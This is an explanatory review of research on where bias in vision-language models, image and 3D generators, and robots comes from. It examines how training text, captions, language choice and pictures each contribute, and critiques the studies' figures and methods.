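The first three models have the same architecture. With ImageNet pictures, removing the labels slightly widened the gaps. Changing the pictures had a much larger effect on the gender gap. Goyal and colleagues credit the variety of the Instagram pictures and the fact that many of them focus on people. However, a category label such as "goldfish" contains far less social information than a caption, so removing labels is a weak test of what language adds.

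Labels appeared more harmful in another test. The researchers fine-tuned every model to assign categories, then counted how often each one gave a human face an animal label, such as "monkey" or "swine". For women with lighter skin, the model first trained with ImageNet labels did this in 6.0% of cases, compared with 0.2% for the model first trained on the same pictures without labels. Using labels in the first stage of training therefore made some errors more common, even though all the models received labels later.

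The evidence on cultural bias is less encouraging for image-only training. *Dollar Street* is a collection of photographs of everyday objects from households around the world. The model trained on ImageNet labels recognised objects in 48.3% of pictures from low-income homes and 77.9% from high-income homes. The larger Instagram model reached 59.7% and 86.6%. The income gap therefore narrowed only from about 30 points to 27, and the gap between Europe and Africa only from 22 points to about 20. Some of the remaining gaps could come from the fine-tuning, since it taught all the models a fixed set of ImageNet categories.

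These tests measure unequal accuracy, whereas Steed and Caliskan measured stereotyped associations. A model can recognise men and women equally well and still associate kitchens more with women, so the larger Instagram model's small gender gap does not show that it lacks such associations.

### One changed letter

Text-to-image systems allow a different kind of test, because researchers can change the text and keep everything else the same. A text encoder, in some systems the one from CLIP, turns the user's prompt into embeddings that guide the image generator. Homoglyphs are characters that look alike but have different computer codes, such as the Latin "o" and the Cyrillic "о". Swapping one for the other changes the encoder's input, though the prompt looks the same to a reader.

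*Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022) uses homoglyphs, or look-alike characters, to bring out cultural biases in the generated pictures. If the generator and its random starting point stay the same, any change in the picture must come through the text encoder. This is stronger evidence that text affects the images than a correlation between the two would be.

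But the bias a prompt triggers need not come from text alone. A Cyrillic letter has no visual culture of its own, so it most likely steers a picture towards one because the system learned from pairs in which Cyrillic text accompanied certain kinds of photographs. Both the captions and the pictures helped to create that association.

### What "the text" can mean

When people say that bias comes from the text, they may mean the prompt, the text encoder's weights, or the training captions. The homoglyph swap changes the prompt, and *Freeze and Reveal* tests the weights. The 2026 warning about language as an anchor is mostly about captions and other training text. A direct test of the captions' effect would retrain the model on the same pictures with different captions. Schrodi and colleagues did this for attributes such as colour and thickness, but not for social or cultural bias.

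Even that experiment might not produce a single percentage, because the photographs, the captions and the filtering can all reflect the same culture and reinforce one another's bias. For example, most pictures labelled "wedding" in a collection might show white dresses because the photographers mostly lived where brides wear white. The caption writers saw no need to mention which kind of wedding it was, and a filter trained on similar pairs may then have scored these pictures as the best matches for the word.

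In a hypothetical example, 90% of the results for "wedding" show white dresses. More specific captions alone reduce this to 80%, more varied photographs alone reduce it to 70%, and both together reduce it to 40%. The captions then account for 10 points if the photographs stay the same, but for 30 points once the photographs are more varied. Both figures are correct because they measure the effect of the same change under different conditions.

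The 15.5% that Weng and colleagues found for text is the effect of removing gender words from the input to an already trained GLIP model. Like the other published percentages, it doesn't measure how much of the bias the caption writers are responsible for.

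## Does it matter which language is the anchor?

If image models pick up habits of description from text, a model trained on Chinese text should interpret some pictures differently from one trained on English. Researchers can test this by swapping the language model while keeping the pictures and the image encoder the same. This comes closer to isolating the effect of the text than masking people in photographs or retraining one encoder.

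### Swapping the language model

Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *See It from My Perspective*, ran such a test with English and Chinese. They began by measuring six existing models, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, on material from the West (North America and Western Europe) and from East Asia. They defined Western bias as a ratio:

$$\text{bias}=\frac{\text{score on Western examples}}{\text{score on East Asian examples}}$$

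A model with a bias of 1 does equally well on both, and one with a bias of 2 does twice as well on the Western examples.

The models named household objects in *Dollar Street* photographs and answered multiple-choice questions about pictures, such as which food a photograph shows (youtiao, a Chinese fried dough stick). They also judged which emotion a work of art evokes. The art came from ArtELingo, where English speakers and Chinese speakers labelled the same 80,000 works. Five people per language had labelled each work, and the researchers kept those on which at least three of the five agreed.

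On every task, more than 90% of the results showed a Western bias. Asking in Chinese instead of English reduced the bias in only 15 of 30 comparisons. But the six models differed in size, training data and much else, so these results could not show where the bias came from.

Ananthram and colleagues therefore built their own models. They started with two language models of the same size, each trained on 2 trillion tokens. Llama2 was trained mostly on English, and Baichuan2 on a balanced mix of English and Chinese. They connected each to CLIP's image encoder with the LLaVA method, using the same pictures. The captions for this step were in English, in machine-translated Chinese, or half in each, which gave six models. The table shows the Western bias on the art task. "One language" means the captions were in the same language as the question.

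| Language model | Captions | Question in English | Question in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | One language | 2.20 | 1.82 |
| Llama2 | Both languages | 2.65 | 1.40 |
| Baichuan2 | One language | 1.98 | 1.16 |
| Baichuan2 | Both languages | 3.40 | No change from 1.16 |

With captions in one language, Baichuan2 had less Western bias than Llama2 whichever language the question was in. With English questions, replacing Llama2 with Baichuan2 lowered the bias ratio by 0.22. Keeping Llama2 but switching the captions and questions to Chinese lowered it by 0.38. Making both changes lowered it by 1.04, well above the 0.60 total of the separate reductions. A Chinese question reduces the bias much more if the language model was trained on a lot of Chinese text.

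Ananthram and colleagues conclude that a balanced mix of languages in the earlier text training reduces bias even for questions asked in English. But their figures for bilingual captions suggest the opposite, since Baichuan2 had the higher Western bias on English questions, 3.40 compared with 2.65. Bilingual training made the model answer questions about art more like an English speaker in English, while its answers in Chinese stayed close to those of Chinese speakers.

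The strongest evidence comes from works that one group of speakers found pleasant and the other unpleasant. Both groups saw the same images, so differences in the images or their difficulty can't explain the result. On these works, the bias with English captions alone was 3.45 for Llama2 and 2.71 for Baichuan2, compared with 2.47 for Llama2 and 1.23 for Baichuan2 with Chinese captions alone.

For questions about pictures, the effect was smaller and less general. When the questions were in Chinese, the bias between English-speaking countries and China was 1.50 for Llama2 and 1.17 for Baichuan2. With a wider set of countries, it was 1.29 and 1.16. For English questions, Ananthram and colleagues claim an improvement only on the art task. They do not list object naming among the tasks with significant reductions in bias.

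The Western and East Asian picture questions also came from different collections, A-OKVQA and CVQA. If the East Asian questions were simply harder, an unbiased model would still score above 1. Comparing Llama2 with Baichuan2 avoids most of this problem because both models answered the same questions.

The bias ratio can also fall because a model does worse on Western questions. Suppose one model answers 60% of Western questions and 30% of East Asian ones correctly, and a second answers 33% and 30%. The ratio drops from 2 to 1.1, although accuracy on East Asian questions hasn't improved. The researchers chose a ratio because the two language models differ in general ability, which would distort a comparison of raw scores, but readers also need the raw scores to know who gained.

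The experiment also doesn't separate the Chinese language from what people write in it. Chinese web pages contain more about Chinese food, schools and festivals than English ones do. A language model could learn what youtiao looks like from a Chinese recipe, but it might learn the same from an English translation. Llama2 and Baichuan2 also came from different developers, who made other choices besides the mix of languages. The results make it likely that text-only training changes how a combined system interprets pictures, but one pair of language models can't show how much of the change is due to language itself.

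### A meeting point in English

Ananthram and colleagues used the logit lens to examine their models' inner layers. A language model normally converts only its last layer's embedding into scores for the tokens in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers to show the nearest token at each one. In the Llama2 models, the inner layers corresponded only to English tokens, even while the model was writing fluent Chinese. In the Baichuan2 models, they corresponded to both English and Chinese tokens, and the tokens were closer to the reasons Chinese speakers had given for their emotion labels.

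*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) offers a general account of this pattern. It proposes that language models develop a shared space where inputs with similar meanings lie close together, whatever their language or modality. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that a central hub in the brain combines information from regions devoted to particular senses. In the models' middle layers, sentences with the same meaning in different languages had similar embeddings, and the logit lens could interpret them in each model's dominant training language. Pictures in LLaVA and sounds in SALMONN, an audio–language model, behaved similarly.

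The paper also reports that changing the model's inner state using English could steer its output in the expected direction, even when the input was in another language or modality. This is better evidence than the logit lens alone, because it shows that the model uses the shared space to produce its answer.

An English meeting point would allow English associations to influence answers in other languages, but it need not erase the distinctions those languages make. The logit lens gives only the token nearest to a state, and two different states can share that token. Suppose the token "cup" lies at (1, 0, 0), and the model's states for two kinds of vessel are (0.9, 0.3, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.3). The logit lens returns "cup" for both, but a later layer could use the difference between them to produce two different words in another language.

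*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 4,900 matched pairs of English and Swahili prompts and found that social biases changed between the two languages. This suggests that not all meaning passes through English, because if it did, a model's biases should be much the same in every language. The study involved only text, but a system that adds vision to such a model would start with these differences.

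### Too little text in a language

A model may do worse in Thai or Yoruba simply because it has seen little text in that language. The remedy would then be more data, and we would learn little about English culture from the errors. *Evaluating Perspectival Biases in Cross-Modal Retrieval* (Saengsukhiran, Chomphooyod and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called 3XCM to show that a shortage of text can still produce errors that look cultural.

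The benchmark covers 138 everyday concepts, such as "train" and "wedding", in 16 countries. The researchers collected images by searching the web for each concept together with each country's name, in English and in the local language. They removed near-duplicates, which left 11,724 entries.

In the main test, the query is a concept in one language, such as the Thai word for "train". The model has to choose between three pictures. One shows the right object from another culture, such as a British train. Another shows the wrong object from the culture of the query's language, such as a Thai dance. The third matches neither, such as the Eiffel Tower. There is no picture of a Thai train, so the model can't satisfy both meaning and culture. The bias score divides the share of cultural matches by the share of correct answers:

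$$\text{SP}=\frac{M_{\text{language-biased}}}{M_{\text{correct}}}$$

The table gives results for five of the ten models. CN-CLIP is a version of CLIP trained on Chinese data. XLM-R-L/14 combines a multilingual text encoder with a fixed image space, and the last two are built on multimodal language models.

| Model | Right object | Wrong object, query's culture | Neither | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
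| CLIP-L/14 | 51.2% | 40.8% | 8.0% | 0.80 |
| CN-CLIP-L/14 | 56.4% | 31.7% | 12.0% | 0.56 |
| XLM-R-L/14 | 85.5% | 6.8% | 7.6% | 0.08 |
| GME-Qwen2-7B | 84.6% | 11.3% | 4.1% | 0.13 |
| Jina-E-v4 | 87.6% | 7.2% | 5.2% | 0.08 |

The bias score depends partly on a model's accuracy, so it helps to look at the errors separately. A model that guessed at random would pick the two wrong pictures equally often. CLIP picked the one that matched the query's culture about five times as often as the irrelevant one, and GME-Qwen2-7B nearly three times as often. XLM-R-L/14 picked the two about equally often, even though its accuracy was almost the same as GME-Qwen2-7B's.

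Saengsukhiran and colleagues attribute CLIP's errors to missing knowledge of the language. CLIP was trained mainly on English, so it learned little about what the Thai word for "train" means. But Thai script on the web tends to accompany photographs from Thailand, so the script itself is a clue to what the picture looks like. The homoglyph experiments with image generators rely on a similar link between writing systems and pictures.

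The benefit of more data can be narrow. CN-CLIP did better on Chinese queries and on Japanese ones, since the two languages share many characters, but not on queries in other non-Latin scripts. XLM-R-L/14 did well in most languages but worse in Yoruba, which was absent from the training that matched its languages to one another.

The researchers also found that languages whose text embeddings were more separate from those of the other languages tended to have higher bias scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This supports the idea that poor understanding causes the bias, though a correlation across 16 languages can't rule out other explanations.

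#### When the query names a country

In a harder version of the test, the query names a country as well as an object, such as "Japanese train" written in Thai. The model now chooses among six pictures, including a Japanese train, a Thai train and a British train. XLM-R-L/14 chose the right one in 77.8% of cases and GME-Qwen2-7B in 59.8%.

In 20.8% of all cases, GME-Qwen2-7B returned the right object from the culture of the query's language instead of the country requested, and in 10.8% it returned the object from an unrelated culture. A Thai speaker who asked for a Japanese train would get a Thai one about twice as often as a British one. Jina-E-v4 had one of the lowest bias scores in the simpler test, but here it also returned the query language's culture more often than an unrelated one, by 19.6% to 13.6%. For XLM-R-L/14 the figures were 7.2% and 6.9%. Saengsukhiran and colleagues call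 this influence of the query's language a "tugging effect". Naming a country usually overcomes it, but it reappears when the model fails to act on the name.

#### Common languages at the top of the list

The same study tested retrieval in the other direction, from a picture to captions in 36 languages. Each picture has correct captions in all of them, so an unbiased model should rank the languages equally. All ten models ranked captions in widely used languages too high, especially near the top of the list.

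To measure this, the researchers compared the languages of the first ten results with an even distribution. They also introduced a version of the score that gives the result at rank $i$ a weight of

$$\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

If five English captions rank above five Thai captions, each language supplies half of the results. The weights raise English's share to about 65% because its captions are nearer the top.

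The weighting changed every model's score by 0.02 or less. Scores ranged from 15.4 for CLIP to 12.7 for XLM-R-B/16plus, a close relative of XLM-R-L/14. The paper describes the 12.7 as "near-zero" bias, which does not fit the number. If the calculation runs query by query, as the published formula indicates, a score of zero is impossible, because ten results can cover at most ten of the 36 languages. The ranking of the models is more informative than the size of their scores.

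#### Scarcity that developers create

Developers cause part of the shortage by keeping only web pictures with English captions. *No Filter* (2024) found that this practice harms CLIP-style models' understanding of other cultures and disadvantages poorer communities.

A filter of this kind looks at the caption but removes the photograph too. A picture of a street market in Bangkok disappears from the training data because somebody described it in Thai. Translating the remaining English captions into Thai would not bring it back. The damage from English-only filtering therefore includes a loss of pictures, whereas Ananthram and colleagues kept the pictures the same and still found a difference. (A later section considers worldwide training data as a remedy.)

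### Associations imported from English

Developers often extend an English model to other languages by training a multilingual text encoder to work with the model's existing image space. English then remains the anchor, even for users who never type in English. The new encoder could pick up the social associations that the English model learned, along with the meanings of words.

In *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) looked for such transfers in four public multilingual versions of CLIP, across ten languages. They had the models match pictures of people with phrases such as "a photo of a trustworthy person", translated into each language. Other phrases concerned status, power and crime. The pictures came from FairFace, a collection of faces balanced by race and gender, and PATA, a set designed to reveal stereotypes. Their main score, maximum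 skew, emphasises the largest gaps between groups in the probabilities a model assigns.

All four multilingual models had a stronger gender skew than their English-only counterparts. In Turkish, Farsi and Finnish, which do not mark grammatical gender, the average skew linking gender and crime was 0.06 for M-CLIP but 3.11 for NLLB-CLIP. Al Sahili and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the models link their languages. They believe NLLB-CLIP's single shared encoder carries English stereotypes into the other languages, and that models with looser links mostly avoid this. They report a similar transfer in SigLIP-2, although its developers had tried to remove biases from it. In Xhosa, for which captions are scarce, SigLIP-2 linked groups with crime even more strongly than in English.

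Sharing an encoder is a doubtful explanation for the striking contrast between M-CLIP and NLLB-CLIP, because M-CLIP also uses a single text encoder for all its languages. Its developers trained that encoder to reproduce the embeddings of CLIP's English encoder. If sharing were enough to import stereotypes, M-CLIP should have imported them too. The models also differ in their training data and image encoders. A convincing test would train one model twice, with and without shared weights, and keep everything else the same.

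A stereotype that appears in Turkish does not necessarily come from English either. Turkish has no grammatical gender, but its speakers can still associate men with crime, and Turkish web pages may contain captions and photographs that reflect this. To show that an association is imported, researchers would have to find it in the model but not in the Turkish data.

Some Xhosa results look more like failures to process the language than imported stereotypes. M-CLIP assigned a non-human label to 3.8% of the FairFace pictures when the labels were in Xhosa, compared with 0.4% in English. NLLB-CLIP and CAPIVARA-CLIP, another of the four models, also made this mistake most often in Xhosa. Translation may have added errors, because the researchers used a language model to translate the phrases, and such models tend to be weaker in languages with little text.

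*Evaluating Gender Bias in Multilingual Multimodal AI Models* (2024) tested models based on mCLIP with people from India. It found a bias towards men for most of 50 traits, and the bias was worse in Hindi than in English. It is hard to tell whether this difference comes from the amount of training data or from grammar. Hindi had less training data, but it also marks gender on many adjectives and verbs where English does not, so the wording of a Hindi prompt can suggest a man.

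The two benchmarks seem to give conflicting results on multilingual training because they measure different things. The models that did best on 3XCM belong to the same M-CLIP family in which Al Sahili and colleagues found more gender skew than in English-only CLIP. A model can learn that a Thai word means "train", and so stop relying on the script, while still associating certain faces with crime.

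Although these models succeed on 3XCM, they can lose distinctions that English doesn't make. They get meanings for languages with few captions by copying the English encoder, so two words that both translate as "cup" get the same training target. 3XCM can't detect this loss because its creators deliberately chose broad concepts, such as food and trains, that exist in every culture they covered.

### Differences in what words mean

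A model may give different results in two languages because the prompts differ in meaning and it interprets both correctly. For example, a request for a lunch box and one for a bento box should produce different pictures. A benchmark that counts every difference between languages as bias would give better scores to models whose output doesn't reflect these differences in meaning.

Grammatical gender provides a measurable example. *Beyond Content* compared five languages that mark gender (French, Spanish, German, Italian and Russian) with English and Chinese, using 800 prompts and three image generators. Masculine forms raised the share of men in the pictures to 73% on average, compared with 22% in English. Feminine forms raised the share of women to 38%, compared with 28%. (The two English figures don't add up to 100%, presumably because they refer to different prompts.)

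The effect was stronger in languages with more training data, whereas a shortage of data would produce the opposite pattern. A model has to learn a language fairly well before its grammar can influence the picture. Whether that influence is correct depends on the word. When a Spanish speaker writes "enfermero", the picture should show a man, because the word means a male nurse. But the French word "sentinelle" is feminine even when the guard is a man, so a generator that shows a woman only because of the word's gender is wrong.

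Grammar does not fully explain why bias differs between languages. Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, built a set of prompts that accounts for differences in grammatical gender, and still found strong biases that varied by language. Rewording the prompts did little to reduce these biases. According to MCML's *Language Shapes Gender Bias in AI Images* (2025), a summary by a German research centre, switching from French to Spanish prompts increased the bias substantially, although both languages distinguish male and female job titles in the same way. For that pair, differences in the training data are a more plausible cause than the languages themselves.

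The art task raises a harder problem, because neither group's emotional response to a painting is wrong. When the bilingual Baichuan2 model answers like English speakers in English and like Chinese speakers in Chinese, the high ratio for English questions partly means that it has learned what each group feels. Matching the answer to the language of the question works well if that language reveals the asker's culture. But Ananthram and colleagues point out that people in many countries speak English and Chinese, and that millions of people in the West and East Asia speak neither. Someone in Singapore who asks in English about a painting would get the response that most English-speaking annotators gave, whether or not that person shares it.

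## Does the bias carry over into 3D models and robots?

Developers build many 3D models and robots on CLIP or a language model, so these systems could take on biases from text the developers never saw. Researchers have described several ways this could happen in 3D models but have measured very little of it. They have tested robots directly for social bias, though apparently not the newest kind of robot policy.

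### How text can reach a 3D model

Bias can carry over most directly through the method behind *ULIP* and *OpenShape*, which train a point-cloud encoder to match a frozen image–text space. Suppose pictures of women lie closer to "nurse" in that space than pictures of men in the same clothes. The training target for a 3D figure of a woman is then also closer to "nurse", and the encoder lowers its loss by reproducing the difference. But it can only learn associations with features it can detect from the points. Without colour in the point cloud, it can't learn an association with skin tone, though it could still learn one with body shape or clothing. A collection of mostly furniture and vehicles also contains few figures of people to learn from.

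Bias can enter earlier, through the shapes and their captions. *Objaverse* (2022) contains over 800,000 3D objects by more than 100,000 artists, all from one website, Sketchfab. With so many artists, a small group's taste is unlikely to dominate, but the count doesn't show where they live or what they tend to model. Pretrained models then write many of the captions, as in Cap3D. ULIP-2 uses the same method as *OpenShape* and also learned from Objaverse.

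A captioning model can strengthen the habits of human writers as well as pass them on. If human writers would call a figure in hospital scrubs "nurse" 60% of the time and "doctor" 40% of the time, a model that always writes the most likely word will call every such figure a nurse. Machine captions may help in other ways, since even a plain description is more informative than an upload title like "new project".

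Many text-to-3D generators rely on a text-to-image model instead of captioned shapes. DreamFusion, an early example, starts from a rough 3D scene, renders it from a random camera position and adds noise to the picture. A frozen image model then uses the user's prompt to predict what the picture should look like without the noise. The program adjusts the scene so that its rendering moves towards that prediction, and repeats the process from other angles. All of the generator's information about how "a doctor" looks therefore comes from the image model.

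According to *Structural Energy Guidance for View-Consistent Text-to-3D Generation* (2026), this procedure, called score distillation sampling, amplifies a bias towards certain viewpoints. Web photographs show some sides of things more often than others, and the image model picks up this imbalance. Its predictions serve as training targets for the 3D shape, so the favoured view can appear on several sides, for example as a head with more than one face. Choosing camera positions evenly does not solve the problem, because the predictions are still biased towards the same view. The paper has only preliminary evidence that the training pictures are imbalanced.

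A social default could spread in the same way if the image model predicts a man from every angle whenever the prompt mentions a doctor. Unlike a second face on the back of a head, which is an obvious error that engineers will try to fix, a consistently male doctor looks like a success. *Text2Face* (2023) and *Consistent3D* (2024) both named inherited bias as a concern for 3D generation, but neither measured it.

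### Stereotypes in generated shapes

The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's *Shap·E* (Jun and Nichol, 2023), a generator trained on several million 3D objects paired with text. It produces shapes without going through a text-to-image model. Jun and Nichol gave it prompts that left details such as body shape or colour open, and the resulting shapes showed common gender-role stereotypes. The researchers show a few examples and attribute them to likely biases in the dataset, but they don't report how many prompts they tried or how often the stereotypes appeared.

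A stereotype could plausibly come from the dataset's shapes or captions, but it could also come from CLIP, because the generator receives each prompt as a CLIP text embedding. Separating these sources would require retraining the generator on the same shapes with a different text encoder.

The way the generator uses the prompt could also make a stereotype stronger. At each step it makes two predictions of the finished shape, one with the caption $y$ and one without, and exaggerates the difference between them:

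$$\hat{x}(x_t\mid y)=x(x_t)+s\,\big[x(x_t\mid y)-x(x_t)\big]$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy shape so far and $s$ is the guidance scale. At $s=1$ the formula gives the ordinary prediction with the caption. Higher values usually give more coherent but less varied results, and Jun and Nichol got their best text-based samples at $s=20$.

In an idealised version of this method, the odds of producing one kind of shape, $A$, over another, $B$, are

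$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\left(\frac{P(y\mid A)}{P(y\mid B)}\right)^{s}$$

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of male and female figures, and "nurse" appears twice as often in the captions of the female ones. At $s=1$, two-thirds of the generated nurses would be women, as in the data. At $s=3$, the odds that a nurse is a woman rise to 8 to 1, or 89%, and at $s=20$ they exceed a million to one. Real generators don't follow this formula exactly, and Jun and Nichol did not measure stereotypes at different scales. But the example shows how a setting that engineers choose for quality could turn a moderate imbalance into a near-certainty.

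Generators also add details that their input doesn't show. Jun and Nichol gave *Shap·E* and an earlier model, Point·E, a picture of a mug with no visible handle, and both added one on the hidden side. The two models represent shapes differently but were trained on the same data. In this test both received the picture as CLIP embeddings, with no caption, so the example again leaves open whether the assumption that mugs have handles came from the training shapes or from CLIP.

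#### Stereotyped objects in pictures

Stereotypes can also affect generated pictures of objects, even when no people appear in them. For *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025), Choi, Lee and colleagues generated 8,000 pictures of eight kinds of everyday objects with five text-to-image models. Some prompts named only the object, and others added a group, as in "car for women". They made 20 pictures for each combination of object, model and group. In 26.6% of the combinations, all 20 pictures shared at least one attribute, such as a rose gold color for women's laptops.

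They also measured how far each group's pictures differed from those for the plain prompt, on a scale from 0 (the same mix of attributes) to 1 (no overlap). The average difference was smallest for middle-aged people (0.222) and White people (0.234), and largest for elderly people (0.302) and women (0.295). Choi and colleagues conclude that supposedly neutral prompts lean towards middle-aged and White people. The difference for middle-aged people may also be small because adding "for middle-aged people" to a prompt suggests little about how a toaster should look.

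This evidence covers only images. A 3D generator guided by one of these image models might well reproduce the pink car, but Choi and colleagues did not test one. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured social stereotypes in 3D generators, avatars or collections of 3D objects.

#### Uneven accuracy without text

*Towards Reconstructing Geographically Diverse Architecture with 3D Foundation Models* (Kriplani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares how accurately three models reconstruct buildings in different parts of the world from photographs, with no text as input. The benchmark has 396 landmarks in 64 countries. Error is the average distance between predicted and true points, divided by the size of the building. For $\pi^3$, the most accurate of the three models, the median error was 2.75 thousandths in East Asia and 1.34 thousandths in Southeast Asia.

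The gaps only partly matched the amount of training data from each region. Southeast Asia did best despite being underrepresented, largely because its scenes were mostly simple church façades. North America did worse than its share of the data would suggest, because many of its scenes had skyscrapers or other buildings in the background. In difficult scenes, the models often attended to sky or plants. When Kriplani and colleagues steered the models' attention towards the architecture without retraining them, errors fell and the regional gaps narrowed.

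Churches and cathedrals make up 41% of the collection from which they drew the landmarks, while temples make up 3% and mosques 2%. A 3D model can therefore work less well for some places than others for reasons unrelated to captions, such as which buildings were chosen and how hard they are to reconstruct. Anyone who found a regional gap in a text-anchored model would have to rule out these causes before attributing it to language.

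### 3D encoders that never learned from text

If 3D models came to resemble text encoders without being trained on captions, they might still absorb the biases of language. In *Escaping Plato's Cave*, Hadgi, Moschella and colleagues (2025) tested how closely such models resemble text encoders. They trained three 3D encoders on Objaverse without text or pictures. One, Point-BERT, learned mainly by filling in missing parts of shapes, and the other two learned to match different partial views of the same shape.

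The highest CKA score between any of these encoders and a text encoder was 0.12, for Point-BERT and CLIP's text encoder. Point-BERT scored 0.04 with RoBERTa, a language model trained only on text. Hadgi and colleagues cite scores of about 0.30 to 0.48 for separately trained vision and language models. The studies used different data, and raw CKA depends on the size of the embeddings, so the exact difference means little. But the low scores fit poorly with the idea that 3D models come to resemble language models on their own. The higher score with CLIP suggests that part of the small resemblance comes from what CLIP's text encoder learned from pictures.

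Next they tried to translate between the two spaces after training. They used 30,000 matched shapes and captions to fit a linear map from text embeddings to shape embeddings, then tested it on 500 new pairs. The matching task was to assign every caption to its shape, with a chance accuracy of 0.2%. The retrieval task was to place the right shape among the five closest to a caption, which would happen 1% of the time by chance.

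The map worked better when the researchers first reduced each space to 50 dimensions with canonical correlation analysis. This method chooses two matrices, $W_X$ for the shape embeddings $X$ and $W_Y$ for the caption embeddings $Y$, to maximise

$$\text{corr}(XW_X,\,YW_Y)$$

It keeps the directions along which matched shapes and captions vary together. For example, one direction might separate animals from furniture in both spaces. It would probably drop a direction that records the exact curve of a chair leg, because captions rarely mention that curve.

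| 3D encoder and method | Matching, CLIP text | Top five, CLIP text | Matching, RoBERTa | Top five, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-BERT, linear map | 15.8% | 23.6% | 7.8% | 15.6% |
| Point-BERT, 50 dimensions, then map | 30.8% | 42.2% | 23.2% | 28.4% |
| *OpenShape*, 50 dimensions, then map | 67.6% | 85.6% | 55.2% | 75.8% |

A different matching method gained even more from the reduction. Its top-five score for Point-BERT with CLIP text rose from 15.2% to 60.2%.

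The reduced space also changed which shapes counted as similar. In the full space, a search with a model of a computer chip returned stacks of square shapes, while in the reduced space, a search with a model of a sheep returned other animals. These examples were selected, but they are consistent with the numerical results. Point-BERT had learned some differences between kinds of objects from geometry alone, but they were hard to find among the purely geometric detail.

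This limits any claim that 3D models absorb bias without being fitted to text. The selected subspace does resemble language, but the researchers found it using 30,000 captions generated by Cap3D. They fitted the comparison to text after training and did not change the encoder. If an encoder arranges shapes mostly by geometry, it has not learned most of the distinctions that words make, so it has little opportunity to learn biased ones. A social bias in such an encoder would more likely come from the shapes, for instance if artists had modelled most of the soldiers as men.

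The low CKA scores do not rule out a shared bias, since CKA summarises all similarities in one number and could miss a bias confined to a few directions. The higher cycle-kNN scores for point clouds and language don't establish a shared bias either, since telling chairs from lamps is enough to score well.

### Robots that act on stereotypes

Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022), in *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, tested CLIPort, a method that uses a frozen copy of CLIP to connect everyday-language commands with objects on a table. In a simulation, a robot arm faced a box and two blocks. The blocks were covered with passport-style photographs of people who had stated their own race and sex. The researchers gave the robot 62 commands, including "pack the doctor block in the brown box" and others that used slurs or words like "murderer". The arm could make up to three moves per trial.

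Over 1.3 million trials, the robot packed blocks with men's faces about 50% of the time and blocks with women's faces about 40% of the time. The largest gap, 11.7 percentage points, was between Black women and Asian men. In one published trial, the robot was told to pack "the criminal block" and packed a Black man's photograph first and a White man's second.

These overall rates combine compliments with insults, so a group that the robot packs less often is not necessarily worse off. The gap does show that the robot responds less readily to some people's pictures. Hundt and colleagues count any statistically significant difference between groups as a malignant stereotype, which is an easy threshold to meet with so many trials, although gaps of ten points are still large. They argue that the robot should refuse most of these commands, because no photograph shows whether someone is a doctor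 or a criminal, so a robot that is switched off would do better by their standard.

CLIPort was trained on household objects, some in boxes with printed faces, so most of its associations between faces and words probably came from CLIP. The researchers did not run the same robot without CLIP to confirm this, and their test could not show whether CLIP had learned the associations from captions or from photographs.

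#### Language models that make a robot's decisions

Some robots use a language model to decide what to do, so text can affect their behaviour without passing through vision. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) tested which facial expressions language models would choose for a robot to show different people. GPT-3.5 suggested sadness for amputees and for Palestinian, blind, mute and paralysed people, and happiness or surprise for everyone else. Mistral 7B suggested disgust for Iraqi, Christian, Muslim and Jewish people.

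*Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1 chose where a robot should deliver a document about maternity, holiday or sick leave. The models received floor plans and short profiles of two employees, "Tom, 25 years old, Asian" and "Mary, 55 years old, American", whose offices were the same distance away. Over 100 runs, the models consistently chose Mary, which gave her more work.

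When the burden is simply getting the task, the study's measure of unfairness is the logarithm of a ratio:

$$L=\log\frac{P(\text{task goes to the person chosen more often})}{P(\text{task goes to the person chosen less often})}$$

An even split gives 0. If Mary received 90 documents out of 100, the score would be log 9, or about 2.2.

The study can't show which attribute mattered, because Tom and Mary differ in name, age and origin. The researchers suggest that Mary seems more experienced, and her age alone could give that impression. The models had to choose the "most suitable" recipient, and the profiles contained little else to judge by. The sample answer in the prompt was also the second employee, which was Mary's position, so the models may partly have copied it. Copying is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the choices became more even when Liu and colleagues randomly changed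 the names, ages and origins.

The profiles were written text, so the robot didn't need to see either person. The result shows that a language model's associations can determine where a robot goes, but it isn't evidence that they changed how the system interprets pictures.

### What newer robot policies keep

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a single network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Developers usually make one by fine-tuning a vision-language model on recordings of robot tasks. Fine-tuning could weaken a bias if the network loses some of what it learned from text, or if that knowledge no longer affects its movements.

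*Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues, 2026) tested this loss of knowledge with 1,720 questions, each with two pictures as possible answers. The robot answers by placing a cube on one of them. Each question appears twice with the pictures swapped, so always choosing the left side gives no advantage. Seven robot models did well on simple concepts, but on richer ones they fell further behind the vision–language models they were built from. Models that were also trained to answer questions about pictures during robot training tended to retain more knowledge.

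The researchers then trained simple classifiers to predict the right answer from each layer of the network. The predictions were most accurate in the middle layers and less accurate towards the end, and they were sometimes correct even when the robot chose wrongly. A stereotype could likewise remain inside a model without affecting its actions. If so, training that helps a robot use more of its knowledge could also lead it to act on the stereotype.

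Language may also have less control over these robots than their design suggests. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, found that the robots often ignore the instruction and repeat familiar movements with objects they saw frequently in training. If so, the choice of robot recordings could matter more than captions. *RoboView-Bias* (2025) benchmarks visual bias in robots that handle objects, and warns that these robots can inherit and amplify such biases from the vision–language models they rely on.

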